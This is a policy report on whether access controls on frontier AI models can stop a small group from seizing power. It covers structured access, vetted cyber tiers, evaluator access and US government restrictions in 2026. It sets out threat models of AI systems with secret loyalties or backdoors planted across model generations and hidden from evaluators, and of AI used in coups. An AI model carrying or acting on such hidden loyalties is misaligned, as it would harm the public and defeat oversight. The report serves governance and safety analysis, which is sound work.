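# Can technical access controls on powerful AI models prevent capture by a narrow group?

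## What capture means and what access controls can reach

An access control on an AI model is any technical means of deciding who can run, change, copy or stop it. Examples include a chatbot login and a vault that no engineer can open alone. Developers usually justify these controls as a way to keep dangerous abilities from criminals, terrorists and foreign spies. Some researchers now ask whether the same tools could also stop company or government leaders from using the most capable models for their own ends. That is harder because those leaders often control who has access.

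### What there is to control

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's output. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without help from the company that made it, and can train it further to change how it behaves.

"Compute" means the chips and data centres that train and run models, and also the amount of calculation they perform. Growth in compute, along with better algorithms and larger datasets, has driven AI's recent progress, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*, a summary of an assessment by more than 100 experts. Stead and Hobbs write in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold over two-thirds of the world's AI compute capacity, and that one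 Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. Someone who stole a model's weights might therefore still lack the compute to run it at any scale.

Most users have no access to a model's weights and reach it through a website or through software that sends requests to the developer's servers. This arrangement, called structured access, lets the provider log requests, block them or close accounts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company releases its Claude models with classifiers, programs that screen inputs and outputs and block things like malware development. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights file, and anyone can download, run and alter it. Nobody can recall the file once it is published. The expert assessment described in IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* found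 that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and trace.

Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. A guardrail-free model, which companies often call "helpful-only", is a version without those refusals. Developers have ordinary reasons to keep one, such as testing what a model could do if misused. Someone planning to seize power would want this version because it would carry out the plan without objecting.

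### Capture, monopoly and misuse

Capture happens when a small group gains control of powerful AI and uses it to take or keep power that others cannot check. This does not include a company that grows very rich by selling the best model, as long as courts, regulators, rivals and voters can still restrain it.

Much writing on the subject treats the two as one problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a single category for the centralisation of power and the unfair distribution of benefits. One expert cites the share of the S&P 500 stock index now made up by ten companies, most of them AI companies. Another worries about the global south's dependence on the north. These may be serious problems, but they call for competition law or redistribution. Restricting who can open a model's weights would do little to solve them.

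Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven concentration of power more narrowly than capture. Their definition has three parts: AI enables an actor to acquire power, the actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully reverse it. A president who used AI to escape the courts for five years would still be a captor, even if a successor later undid the changes.

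The line between capture and monopoly is blurry. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, separates deliberate power grabs from economic forces and from damage to people's ability to understand what is going on, and treats their combination as the greatest concern. Wealth buys political influence, which makes a power grab easier. A dominant firm is therefore well placed to attempt capture, even if dominance is not itself capture.

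Misuse by outsiders is easier to distinguish from capture, where the people who need to be stopped may be the leaders of the company that runs the model. A criminal who wants malware or a terrorist who wants a pathogen has to get past that company, which has strong reasons to stop them.

### How AI could help a few people take power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the most detailed version of the threat in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. In an episode of the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained how coups work without AI. In a military coup, the plotters must convince the rest of the army that they have already won. They seize a radio station, announce that the senior generals are with them, and hope nobody contradicts them. A tenth of the army can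 be enough. An executive coup is slower. An elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until no check remains, as happened in Venezuela. Both kinds need many people to cooperate, and sometimes people refuse. In Ghana, Davidson noted, soldiers who had taken power handed it back because so much of society had turned against the way they governed.

Forethought identifies three ways in which advanced AI could remove that brake.

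**Loyal workforces.** A leader could replace soldiers, officials or engineers with AI systems that obey the leader alone, and could do so openly and even legally. Davidson thought current US law might well allow the armed forces to program military robots simply to follow the commander in chief. In one of the report's scenarios, a military buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority when they conflict.

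**Secret loyalties.** An AI system could appear to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. The person most likely to arrange this is the head of an AI company, who could replace human researchers with obedient AI and order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then build the same loyalty into the next, until an army bought one of the models. Davidson suggested that only 10% of systems would need the hidden loyalty, provided the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. In 2025 the report judged that a company would struggle to do this to a prominent model unnoticed, because it would take so much technical work by so many people. That protection weakens as AI takes over the work.

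**Exclusive access.** A few people could have sole use of AI that is superhuman at hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion. Even if no army had adopted AI, they could break into military systems, build a drone force in secret, or outmanoeuvre their opponents in ordinary politics. They would gain much less if their opponents had equally good AI. Such a gap can open between companies, as costs rise and one developer pulls ahead, or within a company. Rules that keep staff away from a dangerous model may not bind a chief executive, who could demand unmonitored use on grounds of productivity.

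Of these, only exclusive access has visibly begun. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company called it "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", its strongest model line, in a passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had made public. Mills also reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and that people inside both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal for good.

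The debate Mills describes is about the worry that nobody can control these models, and it doesn't address coups. But keeping a model internal for safety still means that only insiders can use it. Mills adds that internal systems do not yet surpass human intellect in virtually every field. Forethought assumes only that AI surpasses top experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and a model could do that in hacking well before it did so in every field.

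### Which of these an access control can touch

Access controls bear most directly on exclusive access, because they determine who can use a model. A company can require a second person's approval before anyone runs a guardrail-free model, or it can let outside bodies use the same model. But access controls also create exclusive access, because every restriction that keeps a dangerous model from the public shrinks the group that can use it.

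Access controls only partly protect against secret loyalties in a model. Planting one requires altering the training data, the code or the weights, and limiting who may do so increases the number of people a plotter must recruit or fool. Auditors with deep access and strong models of their own would also have a better chance of finding it. But once the loyalty is in place, the controls can work perfectly while every authorised user gets a corrupted system.

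Access controls do very little against openly loyal workforces, because a president whose robots obey presidential orders is an authorised user. Protection has to come from the law, from what the developer trained the system to refuse, and from a command structure in which no one person directs too many machines. Access controls help only indirectly. Forethought points out that the risk factors reinforce each other, and that a head of state with sole use of a highly capable AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army. Controls that prevent sole use would make this a bit harder.

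### The likely captors

Forethought names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as people who could capture powerful AI models. The list should also include anyone who infiltrates their organizations, whether a foreign hacker or a senior employee working for someone else, because an infiltrator gains the access of the person whose credentials they use.

How the risk divides among these people is mostly guesswork. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Nonplus acknowledges that the figure rests on gut estimates and a simple model that uses more gut estimates as inputs. Most of the risk involves a head of government. According to the summary,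 "Routes involving an AI company leader only add up to about 8%", which could mean routes where a company leader acts alone or all routes that include one. The first reading seems likelier, because one of the two largest routes is a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. The estimate for companies is low because their own government can see them growing too powerful and has the means to stop them.

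Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, is less sure that those means would work. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a vast lead in ability, and the police and the army might then depend on the leading company's AI to protect them from that same AI. The disagreement matters in practice because, if heads of government are the main danger, moving a control from a company to the state may give it to the more likely captor, even though the move can look like added oversight.

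### Controls on users and controls on operators

Some controls restrain the people who use a model and others restrain the organisation that runs it, and the two are easily confused. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and talk to its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

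The episode had nothing to do with seizing power, but a chief executive who wanted to use an unrestricted model without leaving a record would want a very similar setting. Anthropic has since said it is building controls to keep employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations". These controls are worth having, but they are aimed at accidents. To stop an operator who weakens mitigations deliberately, a control needs some part that the operator cannot change alone, such as a key that another organisation holds.

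Both Forethought and 80,000 Hours concede that powerful people might remove the safeguards in their way. Forethought replies that some safeguards can't be removed without another party's consent, and that many would-be captors are opportunists who would act on an easy chance but would not spend years removing safeguards to create one. The point about opportunists is persuasive for a company executive who drifts into having sole use of a superhuman model, but much weaker for a head of state who is already dismantling the courts.

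### Veto and counterweight

There are two ways to bring in other parties. Under joint control, several parties must agree before anyone can use or change a model, so each has a veto. Under parallel access, several parties can each use a comparable model without the others' consent, so each can counterbalance the others. Forethought recommends both, describing joint control as distributing authority over decisions and parallel access as sharing access to capabilities.

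Joint control fails if the keyholders collude, if one person appoints them all, or if an unguarded copy of the model exists somewhere. Even when it works, five keyholders who get along well are still a small group with exclusive access. Parallel access doesn't block anyone's actions, so it relies on others being able to respond. It fails when their models are not comparable in practice. Forethought warns that sharing a model may not be enough if only a few actors have the compute needed to get the best out of it. An opposition party with a subscription, for example, could not match what a government can do with a data centre. Parallel access also gives more people the model's dangerous abilities, which is why Forethought would share some abilities only with selected overseers.

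Cotra proposes a strong form of parallel access, in which AI companies must sell any model that they use internally. A second proposal would have them train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it difficult even for the chief executive to secretly train a model otherwise. Cotra says both proposals need a third party to verify compliance. Mills reports a debate inside the companies about whether to keep their best models in-house, which would be the opposite of the first proposal. If they do, the counterweights would have to come from rival developers or from trusted partners, the organisations that a developer allows to use a model before or instead of the public.

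### Four questions for any control

Whatever the mechanism, four questions bring out most of what matters about it:

- Who holds the lever?
- What binds the holder?
- Who can remove the control?
- What happens if the weights leak?

Anthropic's biological weapons filters, for example, are under the company's control, subject to its own policies and the law. Anyone able to change one internal setting could remove them from a whole platform. And because the filters screen traffic on the company's systems and are not part of the weights, someone with a stolen copy could run the model without them. A leak would also end the company's exclusive hold on the model. This would plainly increase the risk from bioweapons. It could also reduce the risk of capture, but only if the copy reached several rival groups with the chips to run it.

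## Access through an interface the provider controls

Structured access begins when the provider decides who may have an account and for what purpose, before the user sends any requests. Filters like Anthropic's come later.

### From identity check to suspension

1. **Identity check.** The applicant proves who they are. As Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes, this means producing a physical passport or similar document and sometimes taking a live selfie. An outside firm called Persona runs the check. Organisations also give a legal name, address and registration number.
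2. **Tier.** The provider puts the account in a tier, which determines the kinds of work the model will help with.
3. **Request.** The user sends a prompt to the provider's servers from that account.
4. **Filters and refusals.** The classifiers may block the prompt or the answer, and the model itself may refuse. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published an example in which a user asked its GPT-5.5 model to exploit a known flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. With ordinary access, the system flagged the chat or offered harmless help, such as a scanner that looks for the flaw. With vetted access, the model built a vulnerable demonstration server and the code to attack it.
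5. **Logging.** The provider stores prompts and answers. Anthropic keeps them for 30 days on its most capable models, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, because some attacks show up only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through.
6. **Review.** Automated systems flag suspicious patterns, and a small set of approved staff can read the flagged conversations.
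7. **Suspension.** The provider narrows the user's access or ends it.

### The original case for structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane 2022) named this arrangement and made the case for it. At the time, developers were mostly debating which pieces of their research to publish. Shevlane thought this was too crude, because no amount of published information lets people do only good things with a model. Microsoft researchers had tried a compromise with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with it unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them the complete chatbot.

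Renting out access to the model avoids that problem. The developer can allow some uses, forbid others, and change the rules later. Shevlane distinguished "use controls", which govern what people do with a model, from controls on modifying or reproducing it. Use controls depend on the second kind, since training a model to refuse requests does little if users can retrain it to comply. For the same reason, the developer loses all of these controls once the weights are public.

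Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which outside developers could use only with approval. One reason for this arrangement was fear of mass-produced disinformation, and Shevlane acknowledged that there were also commercial reasons.

Shevlane also answered the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies. Shevlane argued that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules, and that publishing a technology doesn't necessarily spread power. Handcuffs, for example, are widely available, but their availability mainly helps the police, who have the legal authority to arrest people. Similarly, an employee can't use surveillance software to monitor the boss at work.

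The handcuffs argument works for tools that need authority behind them, but less well for a model that finds software vulnerabilities, because a defender can use such a model without any authority over the attacker. Letting a government set the rules is a poor remedy if, as nonplus estimated, heads of government are more likely to carry out the capture.

### Who gets in now

The leading developers now run vetted-access programmes for cybersecurity, where the same skill can repair a system or break into it. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, and OpenAI has two, called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Google DeepMind's Fairwind Program is a single scheme for what the company considers high-priority defenders.

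| Programme | Who can get in | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests and attack code |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
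| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models, plus specialised cyber models |
| Google DeepMind, Fairwind | Organisations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecoms firms | A restricted Gemini model for finding and patching flaws |

The higher tiers have demanding entry requirements. To get Anthropic's Red Team Access, a small testing firm without industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates and recent evidence of its work. It must also confirm that it runs background checks. Even organisations already in Daybreak Red need further approval from OpenAI to use its GPT-6 Cyber model.

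The lower tiers are much more open. Anthropic's restricted line began in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave the model to "a small group" of organisations, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). An independent researcher with a paid account can now apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. That tier includes Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists as available only to approved partners.

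A restricted model and a public one can be the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the publicly available Fable 5 are one such pair, with extra safeguards added to Fable. A user's access tier therefore determines which safeguards apply. None of Anthropic's tiers removes all safeguards, because approval loosens only those for cyber and leaves those for biology in place.

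Providers and customers now negotiate over what the provider records. Many companies in regulated industries could not easily accept Anthropic storing logs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative in which the logs sit in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems still scan the logs, but alerts go to the customer. In OpenAI's version, previewed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert.

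### Safety and revenue

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) makes the security case for vetting users. It proposes "differential access", in which developers promote weak cyber abilities widely, manage access to stronger ones and deny the strongest to all but a few defenders. It also warns that a blanket ban would mostly leave defenders exposed, because attackers can use open models just behind the frontier, steal a better one or build their own. In its most extreme form, the strictest option would bar everyone except the developer and governments. That might suit a defender worried about criminals, but it would also create the exclusive access that makes capture easier.

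Vetting also lets the provider hold back competitors. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes a policy under which Anthropic could silently worsen its model's answers for users who appeared to be training rival systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticized it. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, report that Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding tool, in mid-2025 after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. An Anthropic co-founder said continuing the sales would be "odd." Developers paid more than $37 billion for access to AI models in 2025, and the companies they paid also sell their own applications.

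The contracts allow providers to restrict access for commercial reasons. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the company may suspend a customer, at its sole discretion and without a refund, to preserve the safety, security and integrity of its services "or its business".

The reply is that the danger is real, and Konwinski agrees that it is. Anthropic reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse, ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of it through stolen customer credentials. Anthropic has an interest in that account, but its conduct partly supports it, because a company thinking only of revenue would be unlikely to have imposed a storage rule that banks and hospitals found difficult to accept. OpenAI likewise warns that buying its products does not guarantee access to Daybreak.

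Both motives are probably at work, but individual decisions can still be judged by whether they respond to a real danger. Limits on attack code do, while restricting Windsurf's access over its possible sale to a competitor did not, because the possible sale did not make its users any more dangerous.

### What outside evaluators can see

Evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities get a different kind of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide it into three depths:

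- **Black-box access** lets evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. The provider may turn off filters or supply a guardrail-free version.
- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view inside, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word. Evaluators may also train the model further on their own data.
- **White-box access** opens up the model's internal calculations and the signals used to adjust its weights, and lets evaluators change the goal of further training.

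*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study funded by Google, defines the deepest level of access more broadly, to include the weights, the training data and internal design documents.

The depth of evaluators' access affects how well they can find secret loyalties. Evaluators with black-box access cannot try every possible prompt, and Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only under particular conditions. A loyalty that becomes active only in a constitutional crisis would be very hard to find with these methods.

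Outside evaluators also get little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving access. For example, even next-word probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues think providers can manage much of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and giving evaluators deeper tools through an interface.

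Even perfect white-box access would show what a model can do but not who is using it. If a chief executive spends a month using the model to plan a power grab, its weights stay the same. Some proposed audits would examine how the company operates. The "moderate assurance" level in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) takes months and includes interviews with staff and records of compute allocation and governance decisions. An auditor with those records might notice a large internal computing job that nobody can explain.

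### The same levers in three pairs of hands

Identity checks, access tiers, filters, logs and suspensions all apply to the customer. A provider's leaders can bypass them by having staff run the model outside the public interface, with the filters off and no record kept. Shevlane defined structured access as a way to stop the user from doing harm, so the design did not cover the provider's own conduct.

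The closest thing to an exception is a log that Anthropic keeps of its own reviewers. It records each time a reviewer opens a customer's stored conversation, and the reviewer cannot alter the record. The log protects customers' privacy, but it doesn't cover what Anthropic's leaders ask the model to do.

Suppose a security firm protects an opposition party's computers during an election campaign and uses a restricted model to search them for weaknesses. The provider logs the firm's work, filters its requests and can switch off its account.

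An honest provider might discover from the log that someone has stolen the firm's login and is using it to attack a hospital. The filter blocks the most destructive requests, and the provider suspends the account until the firm secures it.

Suppose the provider's leaders secretly favour the governing party. Their log lists security holes in the opposition's servers. They can adjust the filter so that the firm gets slightly worse answers and misses some of the holes, while their own team works without any filter. A week before the vote, they can close the firm's account for suspicious activity, which would be a believable excuse because an authorised break-in test looks much like a real attack.

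A government that can command the provider doesn't need the provider's leaders to be corrupt. It can demand the log through a legal order, insist on changes to the filter and require the provider to close the account on national security grounds. Honest staff might object and still comply. The provider could go to court, but the election might be over before a judge ruled.

If the logs could be read only with keys the firm held, neither a corrupt provider nor a government could get the list of weaknesses by opening the provider's archive. The provider's filter and off switch would still work.

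### What could bind the provider

**Published eligibility rules** would make favouritism easier to spot. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, recommend that companies publish their criteria for extending, withdrawing or refusing access. Anthropic lists in detail the evidence it wants but warns that providing it doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI names broad factors, including an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Google published no selection criteria when it restricted its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July (TechRepublic, *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*, 2026). Software can apply some rules automatically, such as a limit on users, but the provider can rewrite both the rule and the software, so a rule binds the provider only if someone can enforce it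 under a contract or a law.

A **non-discrimination duty** would go further. Ramzanali and Wheeler want the law to treat AI models like railways and telephone networks, whose owners had to serve rivals on fair terms. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already restricts discriminatory access to large platforms, but the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI services. Ramzanali and Wheeler's argument is about competition, and they don't say how the duty should work alongside safety vetting. A law would need an exception for dangerous users, and a captured provider would use that exception to justify excluding others. Requiring the provider to prove the danger to an outside body would help. Outsiders can partly test compliance by sending identical requests from different accounts and comparing the answers.

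Users can already appeal, but only to the company that made the decision. Anthropic sends appeals against bans to its own Safeguards team. Some flagged users can appeal by verifying their identity instead of losing access entirely, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. These appeals can correct honest mistakes, but they would not help the security firm in the example, because its appeal would go to the people who closed its account. An independent appeal needs to be backed by a law or contract and decided quickly, perhaps with access continuing until the outside body rules.

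**Logs held by outsiders** are the most technical of these additions. The Anthropic and OpenAI schemes show that a provider can monitor a model without keeping the readable records itself, but those records cover the customer's conduct. To constrain the provider, an outsider would need a log of the provider's own use of the model, including use by its leaders, that the company could not edit or switch off. Encryption can protect existing entries but can't show that the log is complete, because someone may be running a second copy of the weights on machines that keep no log. Detecting that copy would take hardware checks or inspections, which a company's leaders are unlikely to accept unless the law or a major customer requires them.

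**Guaranteed access** is most developed for auditors. Companies that sign the European code commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", as Hurel and colleagues report. The code spells out duties under the EU's AI Act, so the commitment has some legal backing, but "sufficient" is open to interpretation. The technical problem is largely solved, since providers can already offer deep access through an interface.

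Legislatures and opposition parties have no comparable guarantee. The three cyber programmes accept government customers, but their published terms reserve no places for a parliament or for the party out of power. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. This is a small part of the government's growing role in access decisions during 2026. If a state with an opposition governor needed Specialized Access to test its power grid, the review would involve the governor's political opponents in Washington.

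Setting up accounts for these bodies would be technically easy, but a law would have to guarantee their access. It would need to be passed before the governing party has a reason to refuse, and to fund enough compute to make the access useful. It would also have to forbid both the provider and the executive from reading the accounts' logs, degrading the answers they receive or closing them without a court's approval. Even then, a government prepared to ignore its courts could order the provider to cut the accounts off, and these bodies would keep access only if a copy of the model were running beyond that government's reach.

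## How the US government came to influence who may use frontier models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government twice restricted who could use a frontier model (one at or near the limit of what AI can do). It ordered Anthropic to stop serving two models to foreigners, and two weeks later it had OpenAI launch a new model to a short list of customers. Neither step needed new technology, because both companies already had accounts, access tiers and ways to shut off access. The table shows how the decision about who got access moved back and forth.

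| From | Model | Who could use it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Anthropic |
| 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 more | Anthropic, after talks with the government |
| 12 June | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No customers | Anthropic, to comply with a Commerce Department order |
| 26 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Organisations on a government list | Commerce Department |
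| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | About 20 customers | OpenAI, with the administration's approval |
| 1 July | Claude Fable 5 | The public | Anthropic, after Commerce lifted its order |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | The public | OpenAI, after a green light from the administration |

### Anthropic's own list

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April and withheld it from the public because hackers could have exploited its skill at finding software flaws. It instead gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

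The idea was to give defenders a head start. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have models of this class within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. By the start of June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

Officials began trying to limit the list of companies with access to Mythos at the end of April, when the White House told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120 (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). It cited security and a shortage of computing capacity. The two sides had only just begun to repair relations after a quarrel over military use of Claude (The Star, *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, 2026). Anthropic replied that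 "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing new partners with the government (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, twice as many as officials had objected to. It credited "several weeks of close collaboration" with its partners, the security industry, the US government and others. Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement what the government had asked for or what changed as a result. At this stage Anthropic could still go ahead if officials objected, though it evidently preferred to have their agreement.

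### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the same day. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a process with three steps:

1. **Classified benchmark.** The government measures a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, then decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
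2. **Government access.** The developer can give the government the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. **Choice of partners.** The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who will have early access.

The second and third steps are part of a framework that the order describes as voluntary. A separate clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

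The order leaves "trusted partner" undefined and sets no limit on how long early access may last. Its 30-day period comes before release to partners, although much of the press described it as a review before public release. The order sets no date for public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* pointed out that the government and a developer could therefore agree to keep a model within a small circle permanently.

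The order also encourages wider access by directing agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the best models "broadly available to national security professionals". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes both documents and warns of gaps in the voluntary scheme. For example, developers might decline to take part, or the government might need more than 30 days to find the dangers.

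### The order of 12 June

Ten days after signing the voluntary order, the administration used a compulsory power. Anthropic had just launched Mythos 5, for approved users, and Fable 5, a public counterpart with stronger safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that Commerce sent the letter.

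The letter gave no specifics about the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's version, that Amazon raised concerns about jailbreaking and Anthropic failed to take them seriously. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud computing backer and was a Glasswing partner.

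### Why an order about foreigners took the models from everyone

Anthropic had no practical way to sort its users by nationality. Its identity checks apply to only some users, and Fable was on sale to hundreds of millions of people. S&P Global (2026) reported that the company shut off access for everyone because it was difficult to tell US from foreign users at scale.

Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, explains that the restriction could also reach software that sends requests to the model automatically. Suppose a hospital chain in Ohio has built Fable into the tool its programmers use. Answering a request from a programmer on a work visa would break the rule, but Anthropic can see only that the request came from the hospital's account, not who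 typed it. An automated agent may also have sent it.

Violating export rules can bring civil and criminal penalties, so a company in Anthropic's position had good reason to switch off access before looking for a narrower solution.

Better identity checks would have spared the American users, but they would also let officials target restrictions more precisely. A provider that knows every user's nationality, employer and location can obey an order to cut off one group while continuing to serve everyone else. The June order was too broad to keep secret, but an order against a few hundred accounts might never become public.

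### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce had sent an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular parties in China, but it had never sent one this broad.

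Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with the legal basis. The regulation that Commerce cited covers military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to every foreign national and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The other is whether using a model counts as an export. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can be a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the technology is released to them. Someone using Fable never sees the weights or the code. Commerce has long classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It also excludes the machine-readable form of a program from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

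According to the essay, Commerce will probably base its argument on distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But under the rules, theoretical or potential access does not count as a release, which weakens that argument. The essay concludes that the legal backing "appears novel and uncertain".

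A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A restriction this short can achieve its purpose and end before most courts would rule on it.

The process inside the government was also short. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter doesn't require their sign-off, so Commerce could impose the restriction alone.

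### Two lists on one day

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, allowing it to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an attachment, Annex A, and to their foreign employees. Supplying anyone else still required a licence. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic told Axios it was working to "provision the approved set of providers", which meant setting up the government-approved accounts in its own system.

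Fable 5 had more safeguards than Mythos 5 but stayed off for longer, because the government was judging the users as well as the model. Mythos went to a short list of known defenders and infrastructure providers, whereas Fable was for anybody.

OpenAI announced its own restricted launch the same day. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that there were about 20 approved customers and that OpenAI had not named any of them.

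Accounts differ on how much say the government had over which customers got access. O'Brien reported that only customers approved by the administration could use the model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) refers more mildly to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it, saying this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI judged that the model did not reach the level of cyber ability the company considers critical.

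### Restrictions lifted, a process left behind

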